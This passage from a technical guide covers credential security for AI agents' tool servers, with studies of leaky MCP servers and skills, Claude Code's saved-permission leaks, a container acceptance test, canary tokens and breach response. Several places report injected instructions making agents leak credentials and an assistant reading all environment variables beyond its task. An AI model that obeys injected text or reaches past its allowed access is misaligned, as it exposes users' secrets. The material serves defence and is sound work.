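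A larger study supports a lower figure. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, examined 7,973 live servers:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 70% of these servers lacked OAuth, compared with 92% of Padilla's. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a system its owner had meant to keep internal.

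Servers can implement OAuth incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. For example, some authorization servers let anyone register a client with any return address. An attacker could register their own address, send a victim a sign-in link and receive the victim's authorization code.

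The 119 servers are not a random sample, because the researchers needed servers that allow dynamic registration and complete a sign-in without special access. Servers that register each client by hand would not have that flaw.

### Token exchange and sender-constrained tokens

Two OAuth extensions could improve on the arrangements above, but support for them is limited.

Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another. Suppose the company's shared issue-tracking server also has to query an internal bug database, and both use the company's authorization server. The tool server could send it this request, shown here without the encoding that the real one needs:

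```text
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=<the token that the developer's client sent>
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
resource=https://bugs.acme.example
scope=bugs:read
```

The authorization server checks that the tool server may act for the developer and returns a new token for the bug database. That token can identify both the developer and the tool server, so the database can apply the developer's permissions and log that the tool server made the request. The tool server doesn't break the ban on forwarding, because the database never receives the original token. However, the authorization server decides what scope to grant in a token exchange, and a careless configuration could make the new token broader than the original.

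Sender-constrained tokens make stolen tokens harder to use. With DPoP (RFC 9449), the client creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The client signs a short proof for each request, containing the request's method, URL and time. The service rejects a token without a valid proof from the matching key. Malicious code can still use the key from inside the sandbox, and can copy it if it is stored there. DPoP therefore gives the most protection when a broker outside the sandbox holds the key.

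The current MCP specification lists neither token exchange nor DPoP among its standards. It also requires clients to send ordinary bearer tokens, which use a different header format from DPoP. Enterprise Managed Authorization, an official MCP extension, does use a form of token exchange so that a company's sign-in system can decide which tool servers its employees may use. GitHub's instructions for installation tokens describe only bearer tokens, so the developer can't use DPoP to protect hers.

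GitHub and AWS offer something similar to token exchange through their own interfaces, without depending on the OAuth extension. The GitHub helper exchanges a signed JWT for an installation token, and `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` exchanges an identity token for a role session.

### Limits of short-lived tokens

#### The long-lived secret behind them

Something has to authorize each new token, and that is often a secret that lasts much longer:

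| Short-lived credential | What authorizes a new one | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Installation token | The app's private key | Create tokens with all the app's permissions, for every repository where it is installed |
| AWS role session | A permanent key or saved sign-in that can assume the role | Start new sessions without the session policy |
| OAuth access token | The refresh token | Obtain new access tokens until it expires or someone revokes it |

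These secrets must stay outside the sandbox, in the helper or in a broker that refreshes tokens itself. A tool server that holds both the access token and the refresh token is hardly safer than one with a permanent token. It is easy to make this mistake by copying sample code. For instance, a Haskell library on Hackage can renew installation tokens in the background, and its examples read the app's private key from an environment variable. Reading the key this way is reasonable in a helper on the laptop but not in the tool server.

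#### Fast attackers

Copying takes only minutes, so even a 15-minute AWS session is long enough for a program that acts at once. Malicious code that stays in the container can use each new token as it arrives. Short lifetimes mainly help when a thief finds a token long after it was issued, such as in an old log file or backup.

#### Coarse scopes

GitHub's issue permission is broader than the server needs because it also covers editing and closing issues, while an AWS policy can be limited to a single file. When a service's scopes are too broad, the developer has to add a broker rule or limit the account behind the token.

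#### Expiry in the middle of a task

If an installation token expires while the agent is working through 50 bug reports, GitHub rejects the next request with a 401 error. The agent may mistake this for a missing permission and ask the developer for a broader token, or it may start over and post duplicate comments.

The helper should therefore replace the token a few minutes before it expires. With a broker, the change doesn't affect the server. Without one, the helper can't update an environment variable in the running server, but it can write the new token to a file that the server reads before each request. The container should mount the folder that contains the file, because if it mounts only the file, it may keep reading the old version after the helper replaces it. For storage, Amazon's client libraries can fetch new credentials from a local address.

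Dhamsania also advises against loading credentials once at start-up. The better reason for this advice is that the server won't pick up a replacement credential. Dhamsania's reason is that nobody can meaningfully revoke a token in a process's memory, which is doubtful because the service that issued a revocable token can reject any copy of it.

#### Consent fatigue

Narrow scopes can mean more approval screens. Since November 2025, an MCP server has been able to request additional scopes when an operation needs them, and the client then sends the user back to the authorization server for approval. Someone who sees this screen several times a day will probably stop reading it, and an attacker could exploit that.

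The MCP specification recommends that a server request all the scopes an operation needs at once, to reduce the number of consent screens. It also directs clients to include the scopes they already have in each new request, so a client's access tends to grow over time. The developer can reverse this by occasionally disconnecting the server and signing in again.

If the server's first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises. The operator should therefore advertise only the basic ones.

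### A separate account for the agent

The developer could also create a GitHub account for the agent and give it access only to `acme/app`. A token never permits more than its owner's account does, so even a classic token from this account can reach only that repository and whatever is public.

Combining an account's repository access with a token's scope can limit an agent more narrowly than an app's issue permission does. On GitHub, an account with read access to a repository can comment on its issues but can't close or edit other people's. If the agent's account has only read access and its fine-grained token covers only issues, the server can read issues, post comments and do almost nothing else. GitHub enforces this limit, so the developer doesn't have to write a broker rule.

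With a separate account, the agent's comments also appear under its own name, so colleagues know who wrote them, and its actions are logged separately from the developer's. The company can suspend the account without locking the developer out. A separate account also limits access on services without adjustable scopes, such as some email and chat systems, where a token gives access to the entire account. On these services, giving the agent a mailbox that receives only bug reports is much safer than giving it a token for the developer's own.

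The disadvantages are mostly practical. The account may need a paid licence, and someone has to protect its password and recovery address. Its access can also grow as colleagues add it to more repositories. If the organization adds it as an outside collaborator, it has to use a classic token, which can't exclude access to the repository's code.

Using a separate account doesn't shorten a token's lifetime, so the account's token should still have an expiry date and stay in a broker. A GitHub App already provides a separate identity with one-hour tokens, so it is the better choice for most teams on GitHub. A separate account is better when it matters that the agent can only comment, or when the service has no equivalent to a GitHub App.

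## Keeping secrets out of tool output, logs and saved commands

Even a one-hour token for a single repository can leak through the issue-tracking server's ordinary output, without any suspicious network connection. A handler might return the token as part of a larger reply, an exception might include it in an error message, or a debugging line might print it.

If the host application adds text containing a token to the model's context, it sends the token to the company that runs the model, usually again with every later request in the session. The agent may also repeat the token in a bug comment or pass it to another tool server, and an attacker can ask for it through an injected instruction.

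### Where a server's output goes

A stdio server sends its tool results to standard output, where the MCP specification permits only protocol messages, and should write its log messages to standard error.

| Output | What the host application does with it | Does the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | Adds it to the context | Yes |
| Error from a handler | Adds it to the context, marked as an error | Yes |
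| Stray text on standard output | Fails to read it as a protocol message, and may ignore it or copy it into a log | Normally not |
| Standard error | Saves it, displays it or ignores it | Normally not |

Yan and colleagues point out that a tool server's exceptions (the second row) reach the client as structured error messages. This surprises many developers, who assume that only they will see them. The messages are useful when the model has misspelled a repository's name and can try again. But if a database library includes the whole connection string in its "could not connect" message, the model receives the password.

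Host applications handle a server's standard error in different ways. Claude Desktop saves it in a separate log file for each server, and VS Code displays it in an output panel. The model doesn't see either by default, but developers often ask a coding assistant why a server is failing, and the assistant may open the log. A server that runs over HTTP doesn't use standard output for the protocol, so its standard output and standard error usually both end up in the operator's logs.

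### How common these leaks are

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are closely related to tool servers. A skill is a folder of instructions for the model, usually with scripts. The agent reads the instructions and runs the scripts itself, often directly on the user's machine with access to the user's environment variables and files. No protocol separates a script's result from its debugging output, so everything the script prints goes into the model's context.

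In February 2026, the researchers took a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, an online marketplace. They used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow these to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with a Claude Code agent and fake credentials, which carried markers that made them recognizable in the output. Each candidate ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with an injected instruction in the content it read. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had done something suspicious.

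Chen and colleagues concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. The careless skills had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 were classed as "information exposure". They attribute the whole class to debug printing, although their definition also includes API responses. In one case, a skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access token and refresh token, so anyone who could get the agent to repeat that output could obtain both.

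The 3.1% could be too low, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not track a secret after a script copied it to another variable. The study's count of skills that leak during normal execution, 466 of 520, seems too high. Chen and colleagues classified 237 of the 520 as vulnerable because of their behavior under injection, after each had leaked at most once in three ordinary runs. For those 237, the result may depend as much on the agent's willingness to follow an injected instruction as on the skill.

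Yan and colleagues studied actual tool servers, but didn't run them. Their program follows a sensitive value through a server's source code to a place where it could leave, such as a log, a web request or a tool result. It flagged 1,317 of 10,655 servers, or 12.4%. A server can match more than one of its six rules:

| What the code does | Servers |
|---|---|
| Prints or logs a credential | 1,110 |
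| Prints or logs personal data, such as an email address | 628 |
| Contains a hardcoded secret | 293 |
| Passes a sensitive value to a web request or tool result | 43 |
| Reads a sensitive file, such as `.env` | 18 |
| Passes the contents of such a file to a web request or tool result | 10 |

Yan and colleagues are most concerned about secrets that reach the model, but they found few. At most 53 servers, about 4% of those flagged, matched the rules that cover tool results, and some of the 53 may be harmless. One of the paper's case studies is a server that puts its API key in the header of a request to an outside service, which is how most API keys work. The count may also miss leaks through error messages, because none of the six rules specifically covers them.

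To check the program's precision, the researchers examined 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192, or 96%. They also report that it missed nothing, but a sample of flagged servers can't show that, because any missed leaks would be in the other 9,338 servers.

A confirmed path means only that the code can write a secret somewhere. One server, for example, logs its complete `Authorization` header, but only when debug logging is on. The researchers didn't establish how often such logging code runs or who can read the resulting logs.

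Carelessly printing secrets was the main problem in both studies, but the damage differs because a skill's debug output goes straight to the model, while a tool server's usually stays in a log on the machine where it runs.

### Commands saved with their secrets

The host application can also write secrets to disk. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a shell command, and one of the answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". It then saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, in the project folder. Suppose the developer wanted to check her new token and approved a command that contained it:

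```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(curl -H \"Authorization: Bearer the-real-token\" https://api.github.com/user)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The token is now in plaintext in the project, and the container can read it there because the developer has mounted that folder.

In November 2026 the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for copies of this file. It found 104,185, of which 1,122 (about 1%) held at least one secret, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, but one organization it warned confirmed that its key had been live.

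The AI security company Lakera also monitored new and updated npm packages and found the same file in 428 of them, as it reports in *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*. GitGuardian counted every secret of this kind that people had pushed to GitHub since January 2025, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026).

| Who counted | Where they looked | What they found |
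|---|---|---|
| Apiiro | Current public copies of the file | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Apiiro | The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and saved transcripts | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |
| GitGuardian | Everything pushed to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 secrets in 23,276 projects; 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them |
| Lakera | About 46,500 npm packages | Credentials in 33 files from 30 packages |

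GitGuardian's total is much larger mainly because it includes files their owners have since deleted. Its monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why it fell.

#### Anthropic's response

According to iTnews, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that Claude Code had not removed secrets in the past and that his team would try basic secret scanning. He also recommended auto mode, in which, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Cherny agreed when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could happen in auto mode.

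Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates one. GitGuardian disputes this because, in the roughly 3,000 occurrences it reviewed, every secret was in a rule with the exact form that Claude Code's permission prompt writes. Both could be partly right if people created the files by hand and Claude Code later added rules to them.

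The protection is weak. Claude Code adds the file to the developer's personal ignore list, which stays on her laptop. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* lists the cases this doesn't cover, including a clone on another machine and a file somebody has already committed. Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories.

#### Preventing it

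The developer can keep secrets out of the saved rules by referring to a variable, as in `Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN`, instead of typing the value. The command's process still receives the real token as an argument while it runs, but Claude Code saves only the variable's name.

Apiiro also recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands. A pattern that allows every `curl` command also allows one that uploads a file to an untrusted server, so a narrow pattern, such as `npm test` with any options, is much safer.

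The project's `.gitignore` should list `.claude/settings.local.json`, so everyone who clones the repository gets the rule. On GitLab, a push rule can also reject any push that adds the file. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* warns that such a rule checks only newly added files, so a team has to remove existing copies first.

### Secrets in chats and transcripts

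Users often put secrets into the context themselves. If the developer pastes her token into the chat and asks the assistant to test it, the token goes to the model's provider and into the saved conversation. The assistant may also include the token in a command and ask for permission to run it, and her approval can save the command, with the token, in the settings file. She should enter the token in the host application's secret prompt or the OS keychain instead. If she has already pasted it, she should replace it, because deleting the conversation from her laptop doesn't delete the provider's copy.

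Claude Code keeps transcripts under `~/.claude/projects`. They contain tool results as well as the user's messages, so a token that a server returned once may still be there weeks later. One developer, writing as Rentier Digital, had 1.1 GB of transcripts and considered them a goldmine for any malicious package running under the same account. Cybernews reports that Apiiro found secrets in transcripts, agent memory files and deployment notes that developers had committed to GitHub.

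Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` can also expose secrets. Coding agents read them at the start of every session, so any secret in them enters the model's context each time, as Radware's *The New .env* points out. A developer might add a test password so that the agent can run the tests, then commit the file for the rest of the team.

An agent can also find secrets without anyone pasting them. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. Claude Code's settings can stop it from reading particular files, and an example from Anthropic blocks `.env` files and a `secrets` folder. A script the agent runs may still be able to open blocked files, so it is safer to keep them out of the agent's sandbox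 altogether.

Claude Code also makes timestamped backups of its configuration files and keeps the five most recent, according to the same documentation. The developer's old GitHub token was in `~/.claude.json`, so several backups may still contain it even though she removed it from that file. She has already replaced that token but should check the backups for others.

### Five fixes, in order

The earlier fixes in this list protect against more kinds of leak than the later ones, and they depend less on recognizing a secret.

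1. **Keep the value out of the process.** If a credential broker holds the GitHub token, the server has only a placeholder to return, log or print. The broker may need to mask replies from GitHub, as described earlier, but the server's own mistakes become nearly harmless.

2. **Return selected fields only.** A handler that passes on a service's whole reply also passes on whatever the service adds to it later. Some replies contain credentials that don't look like credentials. When a program asks GitHub's API for a file in a private repository, for example, the reply includes a download link with a temporary token in it. Amazon's pre-signed links to stored files work in a similar way.

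3. **Redact errors.** The handler should catch exceptions and write its own short message. A status code is safe to include, and it lets the agent distinguish a missing issue (404) from an expired token (401).

4. **Separate the logs.** The server should log to standard error and leave out headers and full requests. The log file should be outside any folder the agent can read. Docker by default also keeps its own copy of both output streams, including every tool result, until it removes the container. The developer can prevent this by adding `--log-driver none` to her `docker run` command.

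5. **Scan what is left.** A filter on the tool results can mask anything that still looks like a secret. It is useful for the developer's server because bug reports are free text, and customers sometimes paste their own tokens into them. The log files in her team's storage folder carry the same risk.

Here is a handler that makes three of these mistakes. `API` is the address of her repository in GitHub's API, and `HEADERS` contains the token:

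```python
@mcp.tool()
def get_issue(number: int) -> dict:
    log.debug("Issue %s, headers %s", number, HEADERS)
    reply = requests.get(f"{API}/issues/{number}", headers=HEADERS)
    if not reply.ok:
        raise RuntimeError(f"Failed: {reply.request.headers}")
    return reply.json()
```

The debug line writes the token to the log. If GitHub refuses the request, the error message sends the same header to the model. And a successful call returns every field in GitHub's reply. This version corrects all three:

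```python
@mcp.tool()
def get_issue(number: int) -> dict:
    try:
        reply = requests.get(f"{API}/issues/{number}",
                             headers=HEADERS, timeout=10)
    except requests.RequestException:
        raise RuntimeError("Could not reach GitHub") from None
    if not reply.ok:
        log.warning("Issue %s: status %s", number, reply.status_code)
        raise RuntimeError(f"GitHub returned {reply.status_code}")
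    issue = reply.json()
    return {f: issue[f] for f in ("number", "title", "state", "body")}
```

`from None` keeps the original exception, which might contain sensitive details, out of the printed traceback. The `body` field still contains whatever the bug's reporter wrote, so it should go through the filter in the fifth step.

### What redaction misses

A filter can look for known values, such as the server's own token, or for patterns, such as the `ghp_` at the start of a classic GitHub token. Both methods have gaps:

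| How the secret appears | Why a filter may miss it |
|---|---|
| Encoded, for example in Base64 | The characters are different. A token even has three possible Base64 forms, depending on how many characters come before it |
| Split across two fields or two tool calls | Neither part matches the whole |
| As an ordinary-looking password | It has no pattern to match |

The third gap is that secret scanners miss many of these files. Apiiro ran two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 settings files that contained secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 of them, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215, according to iTnews. Cybernews explains that many of the secrets were passwords typed after something like `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p`, where they look like any other word in a command.

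Searching for known values can catch such a password, but the filter has to hold a copy of it. If the password is a common word, the filter will also mask that word in unrelated text. Pattern filters can produce false alarms too. A Git commit identifier is usually 40 random-looking characters, much like some older tokens, and masking it would break the issue tracker's new feature for linking bugs to commits.

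The server is the easiest place to search for known secret values because it already has them. The host application is a better place for a general filter, since it handles the results of every tool server and can check them before they reach the model. Chen and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks do this for anything a skill prints. If the host application sets a server's environment variables, it also has those values and could search for them.

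Neither filter will stop malicious code, which can reverse the token's characters or send them one at a time.

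## Testing the setup, rotating keys and responding to a leak

The developer's container now has a read-only deploy key, temporary AWS credentials for one storage folder and a placeholder instead of its GitHub token. A typo or a software update could undo any of these protections without an error message, so she should test them from inside the container by trying what malicious code would try.

### An acceptance test

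The first five checks use decoys, made-up strings that no service accepts. If a check fails, no real secret ends up in her terminal or her coding assistant's context. Before starting the server, she puts a different decoy in each of four places:

- `decoy-broker` replaces the GitHub token in the broker.
- `decoy-storage` replaces the secret part of the AWS credentials that the helper passes to the container.
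- `decoy-shell` goes into a variable in the terminal from which she starts her host application.
- `decoy-home` goes into a file in her home directory.

She then opens a shell in the container with `docker exec -it issues sh` and runs these commands:

```bash
# 1. Environment variables
tr '\0' '\n' < /proc/1/environ
# 2. Files
grep -rlE 'decoy-|PRIVATE KEY' /work /keys /root /home /etc /tmp 2>/dev/null
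# 3. Sockets
find / -type s 2>/dev/null
# 4. Cloud metadata address
curl -m 5 --noproxy '*' -i http://169.254.169.254/latest/meta-data/
# 5. An unapproved host, directly and then through the broker
curl -m 5 --noproxy '*' -I https://example.com
curl -m 5 -I https://example.com
```

If the image has no shell or `curl`, she can use the same options to start an image that has both, but this won't test anything built into the original image.

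The sixth check needs working credentials, because GitHub rejects a decoy whatever the scope. She puts the real token back in the broker, restarts the server and requests issues from two private repositories, only one of which the server should reach:

```bash
# 6. An action outside the token's scope
for repo in app billing; do
  curl -s -o /dev/null -w "$repo %{http_code}\n" \
    -H "Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN" \
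    "https://api.github.com/repos/acme/$repo/issues"
done
```

| Check | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Variables | The GitHub placeholder, `decoy-storage` and ordinary settings | `decoy-broker`: the server receives the real token. `decoy-shell`: it inherits variables from her terminal |
| 2. Files | Only `/keys/deploy_key` | Her home directory, or another folder with a secret in it, is visible to the server |
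| 3. Sockets | None, except any that the server creates | The server may be able to use her SSH agent, the Docker daemon or the session bus |
| 4. Metadata | No reply | The server can reach the metadata service |
| 5. Unapproved host | Both requests fail | If the first succeeds, code can bypass the broker. If only the second does, the broker allows too many hosts |
| 6. Scope | 200 for `app`, an error for `billing` | 200 for both: the server can read other repositories. An error for both: the connection is broken, so the check proves nothing |

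In Docker Sandboxes, the placeholder in the first check is a value such as `proxy-managed`, according to Docker.

The fourth check is useful only on a cloud machine, since a laptop has no metadata service. A 401 error counts as a failure, because it means the request reached the service and lacked only a session token. She should also repeat the check without `--noproxy`, because a broker running on the cloud machine might forward the request. The metadata service would then receive the request from the machine itself, and the hop limit wouldn't block it.

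An error in the sixth check may come from the broker's rules instead of GitHub. To find out what the token itself permits, she can send the `billing` request from her laptop, outside the broker. The commands `aws s3 ls s3://acme-files/payroll/` and `git ls-remote git@github.com:acme/billing.git` test the other two credentials the same way, and both should fail. These requests only read data, so they do no harm if they succeed. She should test forbidden writes on a throwaway repository.

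The test is worth repeating after every update to the image, the host application or the broker.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a decoy that raises an alert when someone uses it. It might reveal a theft that happens after the setup has passed its tests, which those tests can't detect.

The security company Thinkst gives out AWS keys for this purpose. They belong to Thinkst's own AWS account and have no permissions, but a thief has to try them to find that out. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) explains that the alert includes the IP address, the operation the thief tried and details of the software that made the call. The alert can arrive two to 30 minutes late because it first passes through Amazon's logging system, according to Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*.

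In April 2025, an attacker exploited a vulnerable GitHub workflow at Grafana Labs and stole secrets that included canary AWS keys. The attacker ran the secret scanner TruffleHog to see which keys worked, and the scanner's request to AWS set off an alert. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) says the alert revealed where the attacker had got in, and that the company contained the intrusion within minutes. Grafana Labs uses a separate canary for each location, so one alert can identify the source.

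The developer could put one canary in `~/.aws/credentials` on her laptop, under a profile name that she never uses, and another in the container's environment. A compromised library that copies every environment variable would take the second one. Her egress allowlist blocks most of AWS, so the container's canary would normally raise an alert only after someone had copied it out of the container. A coding assistant looking for a working key might cause a false alarm by trying the canary on her laptop. Several employees at Grafana Labs set off canaries by accident before the company announced them.

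Canaries have large blind spots:

- **Misuse in place.** If an injected instruction makes the agent post a log file as a comment, nobody touches the canary.
- **Selective thieves.** Someone who steals the GitHub token and ignores the AWS key raises no alert.
- **Recognizable decoys.** An AWS access key ID encodes the number of the account that issued it, as Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* explains. An attacker can compare that number with a list of known canary accounts without contacting AWS. According to Grafana Labs, TruffleHog recognizes the free canaries this way, so the company pays for ones that it doesn't recognize.
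- **Unlogged requests.** CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, doesn't record downloads of stored files unless the customer turns that on. For long-lived keys, AWS also keeps a record of the last use, and Tracebit considers this hard to evade.

A company that makes its own canaries should explicitly deny them every action. Tracebit warns that giving them no permissions isn't enough, because another resource's policy could still grant them access.

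### Replacing a key without an outage

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one. The old and new credentials both have to work for a while to avoid an interruption. AWS makes this possible by allowing two access keys per user (*How IAM users can manage their own access keys*).

Suppose the helper that requests the developer's storage sessions still identifies itself with a permanent AWS key. TechTarget's *Rotate AWS access keys to boost cloud security* gives a sequence that she could follow:

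1. **Create a second key** with `aws iam create-access-key`, and store it in the OS keychain.
2. **Switch the helper to the new key**, and check that the tool server can still read its folder.
3. **Find out whether anything still uses the old key**, with `aws iam get-access-key-last-used`.
4. **Deactivate the old key** with `aws iam update-access-key`. If something breaks, she can reactivate it.
5. **Delete the old key** once everything has worked for a few days.

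GitHub tokens have no equivalent of the fourth step. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, nobody can restore a revoked token, so she should confirm that the new token works before revoking the old one.

#### Old copies in memory

A server that reads its token only at start-up needs a restart to pick up a new one. If the token is in an environment variable, `docker restart` isn't enough, because Docker reuses the values from when it created the container. The host application has to create a new container, which it does when the developer stops and starts the server, because her command includes `--rm`.

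Brokers and wrappers may also hold old values. When Docker Sandboxes fetches a service's secret from 1Password or another program, it caches it for 55 minutes by default. If it fetched the old token at 9:59 and she replaced the 1Password entry at 10:00, the proxy could keep sending the old token until 10:54. She should wait at least an hour before revoking the old token, or set `--refresh on-demand`, which makes Docker fetch the secret for every use. Custom secrets already work that way unless the user sets a cache time.

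#### How often to rotate

The University of Illinois' *Secret Management Resources for Software Developers* (2026) recommends automated rotation at least every 90 days. AWS's *Secure access keys* says only to update keys "when needed", such as after a suspected compromise. Scheduled rotation limits how long an undetected thief can use a key. It also gives the team practice. The university found that the staff who coped best with a leak had already automated and tested the process. With one-hour tokens, only the long-lived secret used to obtain them needs scheduled rotation.

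#### Shared tokens

A shared token is much harder to replace. Suppose 12 developers and three build jobs use the same GitHub token. Someone has to find all 15 copies, send out the new value securely and get every server restarted before revoking the old token. Any build job they miss will fail, perhaps weeks later. Owners have good reason to put this off, which may partly explain why more than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. If each server has its own token, the owner can replace it in a few minutes without affecting anyone else.

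### Telling the server's actions from the user's

Separate credentials also make logs more useful. Suppose someone closed 30 bug reports. If the tool server uses the developer's personal token, GitHub attributes the closures to her account, whether she, the agent or a thief closed them.

| Identity that the server uses | What the service's log can show |
|---|---|
| The developer's own account | That she or something using her account acted |
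| One GitHub App for several servers | That one of the servers acted |
| A separate GitHub App or account for this server | That this server, or someone with its credentials, acted |

AWS likewise recommends a different access key for each application, so that each has its own entries in CloudTrail. For role sessions, the role's trust policy can require a "source identity", a label that the helper sets when it assumes the role. Nobody can change this label afterwards, even by using the session to assume another role, whereas the session name can change at that point.

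Even a separate identity doesn't show who requested the action. If a company's shared issue-tracking server uses one app for all employees, it needs its own log of each call's user, time, function, resource and result. Malicious code in the server can falsify this log, so a broker's log, kept outside the sandbox, is a useful check.

Some logs have to be turned on before an incident happens. GitHub's *Respond to a security incident* assumes that an enterprise already exports its audit log and records the source IP address of each event.

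### Responding to a leak

Suppose the developer learns that malware on her laptop has copied the helper's permanent AWS key and an old personal GitHub token. She should replace both from another machine, because the malware could steal the new ones too.

#### 1. Revoke at the issuer

Deleting a secret from the laptop doesn't disable the thief's copy. GitHub and AWS check whether a credential is valid, not where copies of it are stored, so only the issuer can make it stop working.

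| Credential | How to revoke it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token | Delete it in the account's settings | SSH keys created with it, if an organization owner revoked the token instead |
| Installation token | Send `DELETE /installation/token`, or uninstall the app | New tokens, if the thief also has the app's private key and the app is still installed |
| Deploy key | Delete it in the repository's settings | Nothing on GitHub, but the thief keeps any copied code |
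| AWS access key | Deactivate it, then delete it | Temporary credentials that the thief has already requested |

Anyone who finds a leaked personal access token can also submit it to GitHub for revocation, without signing in.

Sources differ on whether to revoke first. GitGuardian's *What to do if you expose a secret* advises checking what will break before revoking anything. Kruse's *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key* recommends promptly disabling a key that can read sensitive data, but replacing one that can read only public data before disabling it. For the issue tracker, an hour's outage would do little harm, so the developer should revoke at once. Speed matters most for a secret posted in public. When a writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center posted canary AWS keys to GitHub, someone tried them within minutes.

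GitHub automatically revokes its own tokens when someone pushes them to a public repository. AWS blocks only certain actions with a publicly exposed key, to keep the customer's systems running, and the owner still has to disable the key.

#### 2. End active sessions

Suppose the thief used the AWS key at 14:03 on Monday to request temporary credentials that last 36 hours, and the developer deactivated the key at 14:10. The temporary credentials would still work until 02:03 on Wednesday because, as Kruse explains, replacing the key doesn't cancel them.

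AWS checks permissions on every request, so an administrator can block these credentials by attaching this policy to the user:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-07T14:15:00Z"}
    }
  }]
}
```

It denies every request made with temporary credentials issued before that time, though it may take a few minutes to take effect. It doesn't affect the permanent key, so she has to deactivate that too. Kruse's alternatives are to delete the user or to deny the user everything for 36 hours.

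If the thief used the key to assume the storage role, the role needs its own block. The "Revoke active sessions" button attaches a similar policy to the role, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. This cuts off everyone using the role until they start new sessions. They may also need to delete `~/.aws/cli/cache`, where the AWS command-line tool keeps credentials until they expire.

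AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes how to block a single session by its name or source identity. This is less disruptive, but whoever assumes a role chooses the session name, so a thief with a working key could start another session under a different name. For roles that come from the company's login page, AWS IAM Identity Center, an administrator has to end the sessions in Identity Center instead.

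#### 3. Look for new access

The thief may have used the stolen credential to create another one. On GitHub, the developer checks for unfamiliar deploy keys, webhooks (automatic messages to an outside address), apps, workflow files and self-hosted runners, which are machines that run the company's build jobs. She also checks her account's SSH keys and each repository's collaborators. On AWS, she looks for new users, access keys and roles. This step is very short if the stolen credential could only read one folder.

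#### 4. Read the logs

She searches for everything done with the credential between its theft and its revocation. She can filter CloudTrail by access key, as the UK Ministry of Justice's *AWS leaked credentials* describes. Temporary credentials have their own key IDs, beginning with `ASIA`, so she has to search for those separately. CloudTrail's record of the request that created them shows who made it. If CloudTrail wasn't recording file downloads, the thief may have read files that don't appear in the results.

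GitHub advises saving evidence before cleaning up. If she suspects the container as well, she can freeze it with `docker pause issues` while she copies its files. Stopping the container would delete its files because it was started with `--rm`.

#### 5. Replace dependent secrets

The thief may also have taken any secret that the stolen credential gave access to. The GitHub token could read 40 repositories, including old commits that contain passwords, and the log files in the bug reports may contain customers' tokens. GitHub recommends replacing a secret if there is any possibility that it was exposed. The developer first replaces the secrets that could give the thief further access, such as deployment passwords, and tells the customers whose tokens may have been exposed.

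#### 6. Clean files and Git history

Cleaning comes last because it doesn't stop a copied secret from working. Removing the secret in a new commit leaves it in earlier ones, as in the Hush study that Help Net Security reported. Rewriting the history removes it from the main repository, but GitGuardian's *Leaks remediation* warns that forks and other people's copies may still contain it. If she can't revoke a secret immediately, making the repository private hides it from most people in the meantime.

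She removes the malware from the laptop or reinstalls the system, then deletes the old credentials from the laptop's configuration files, backups and saved transcripts. Next, she issues the new credentials and reruns the acceptance test before reconnecting the server.
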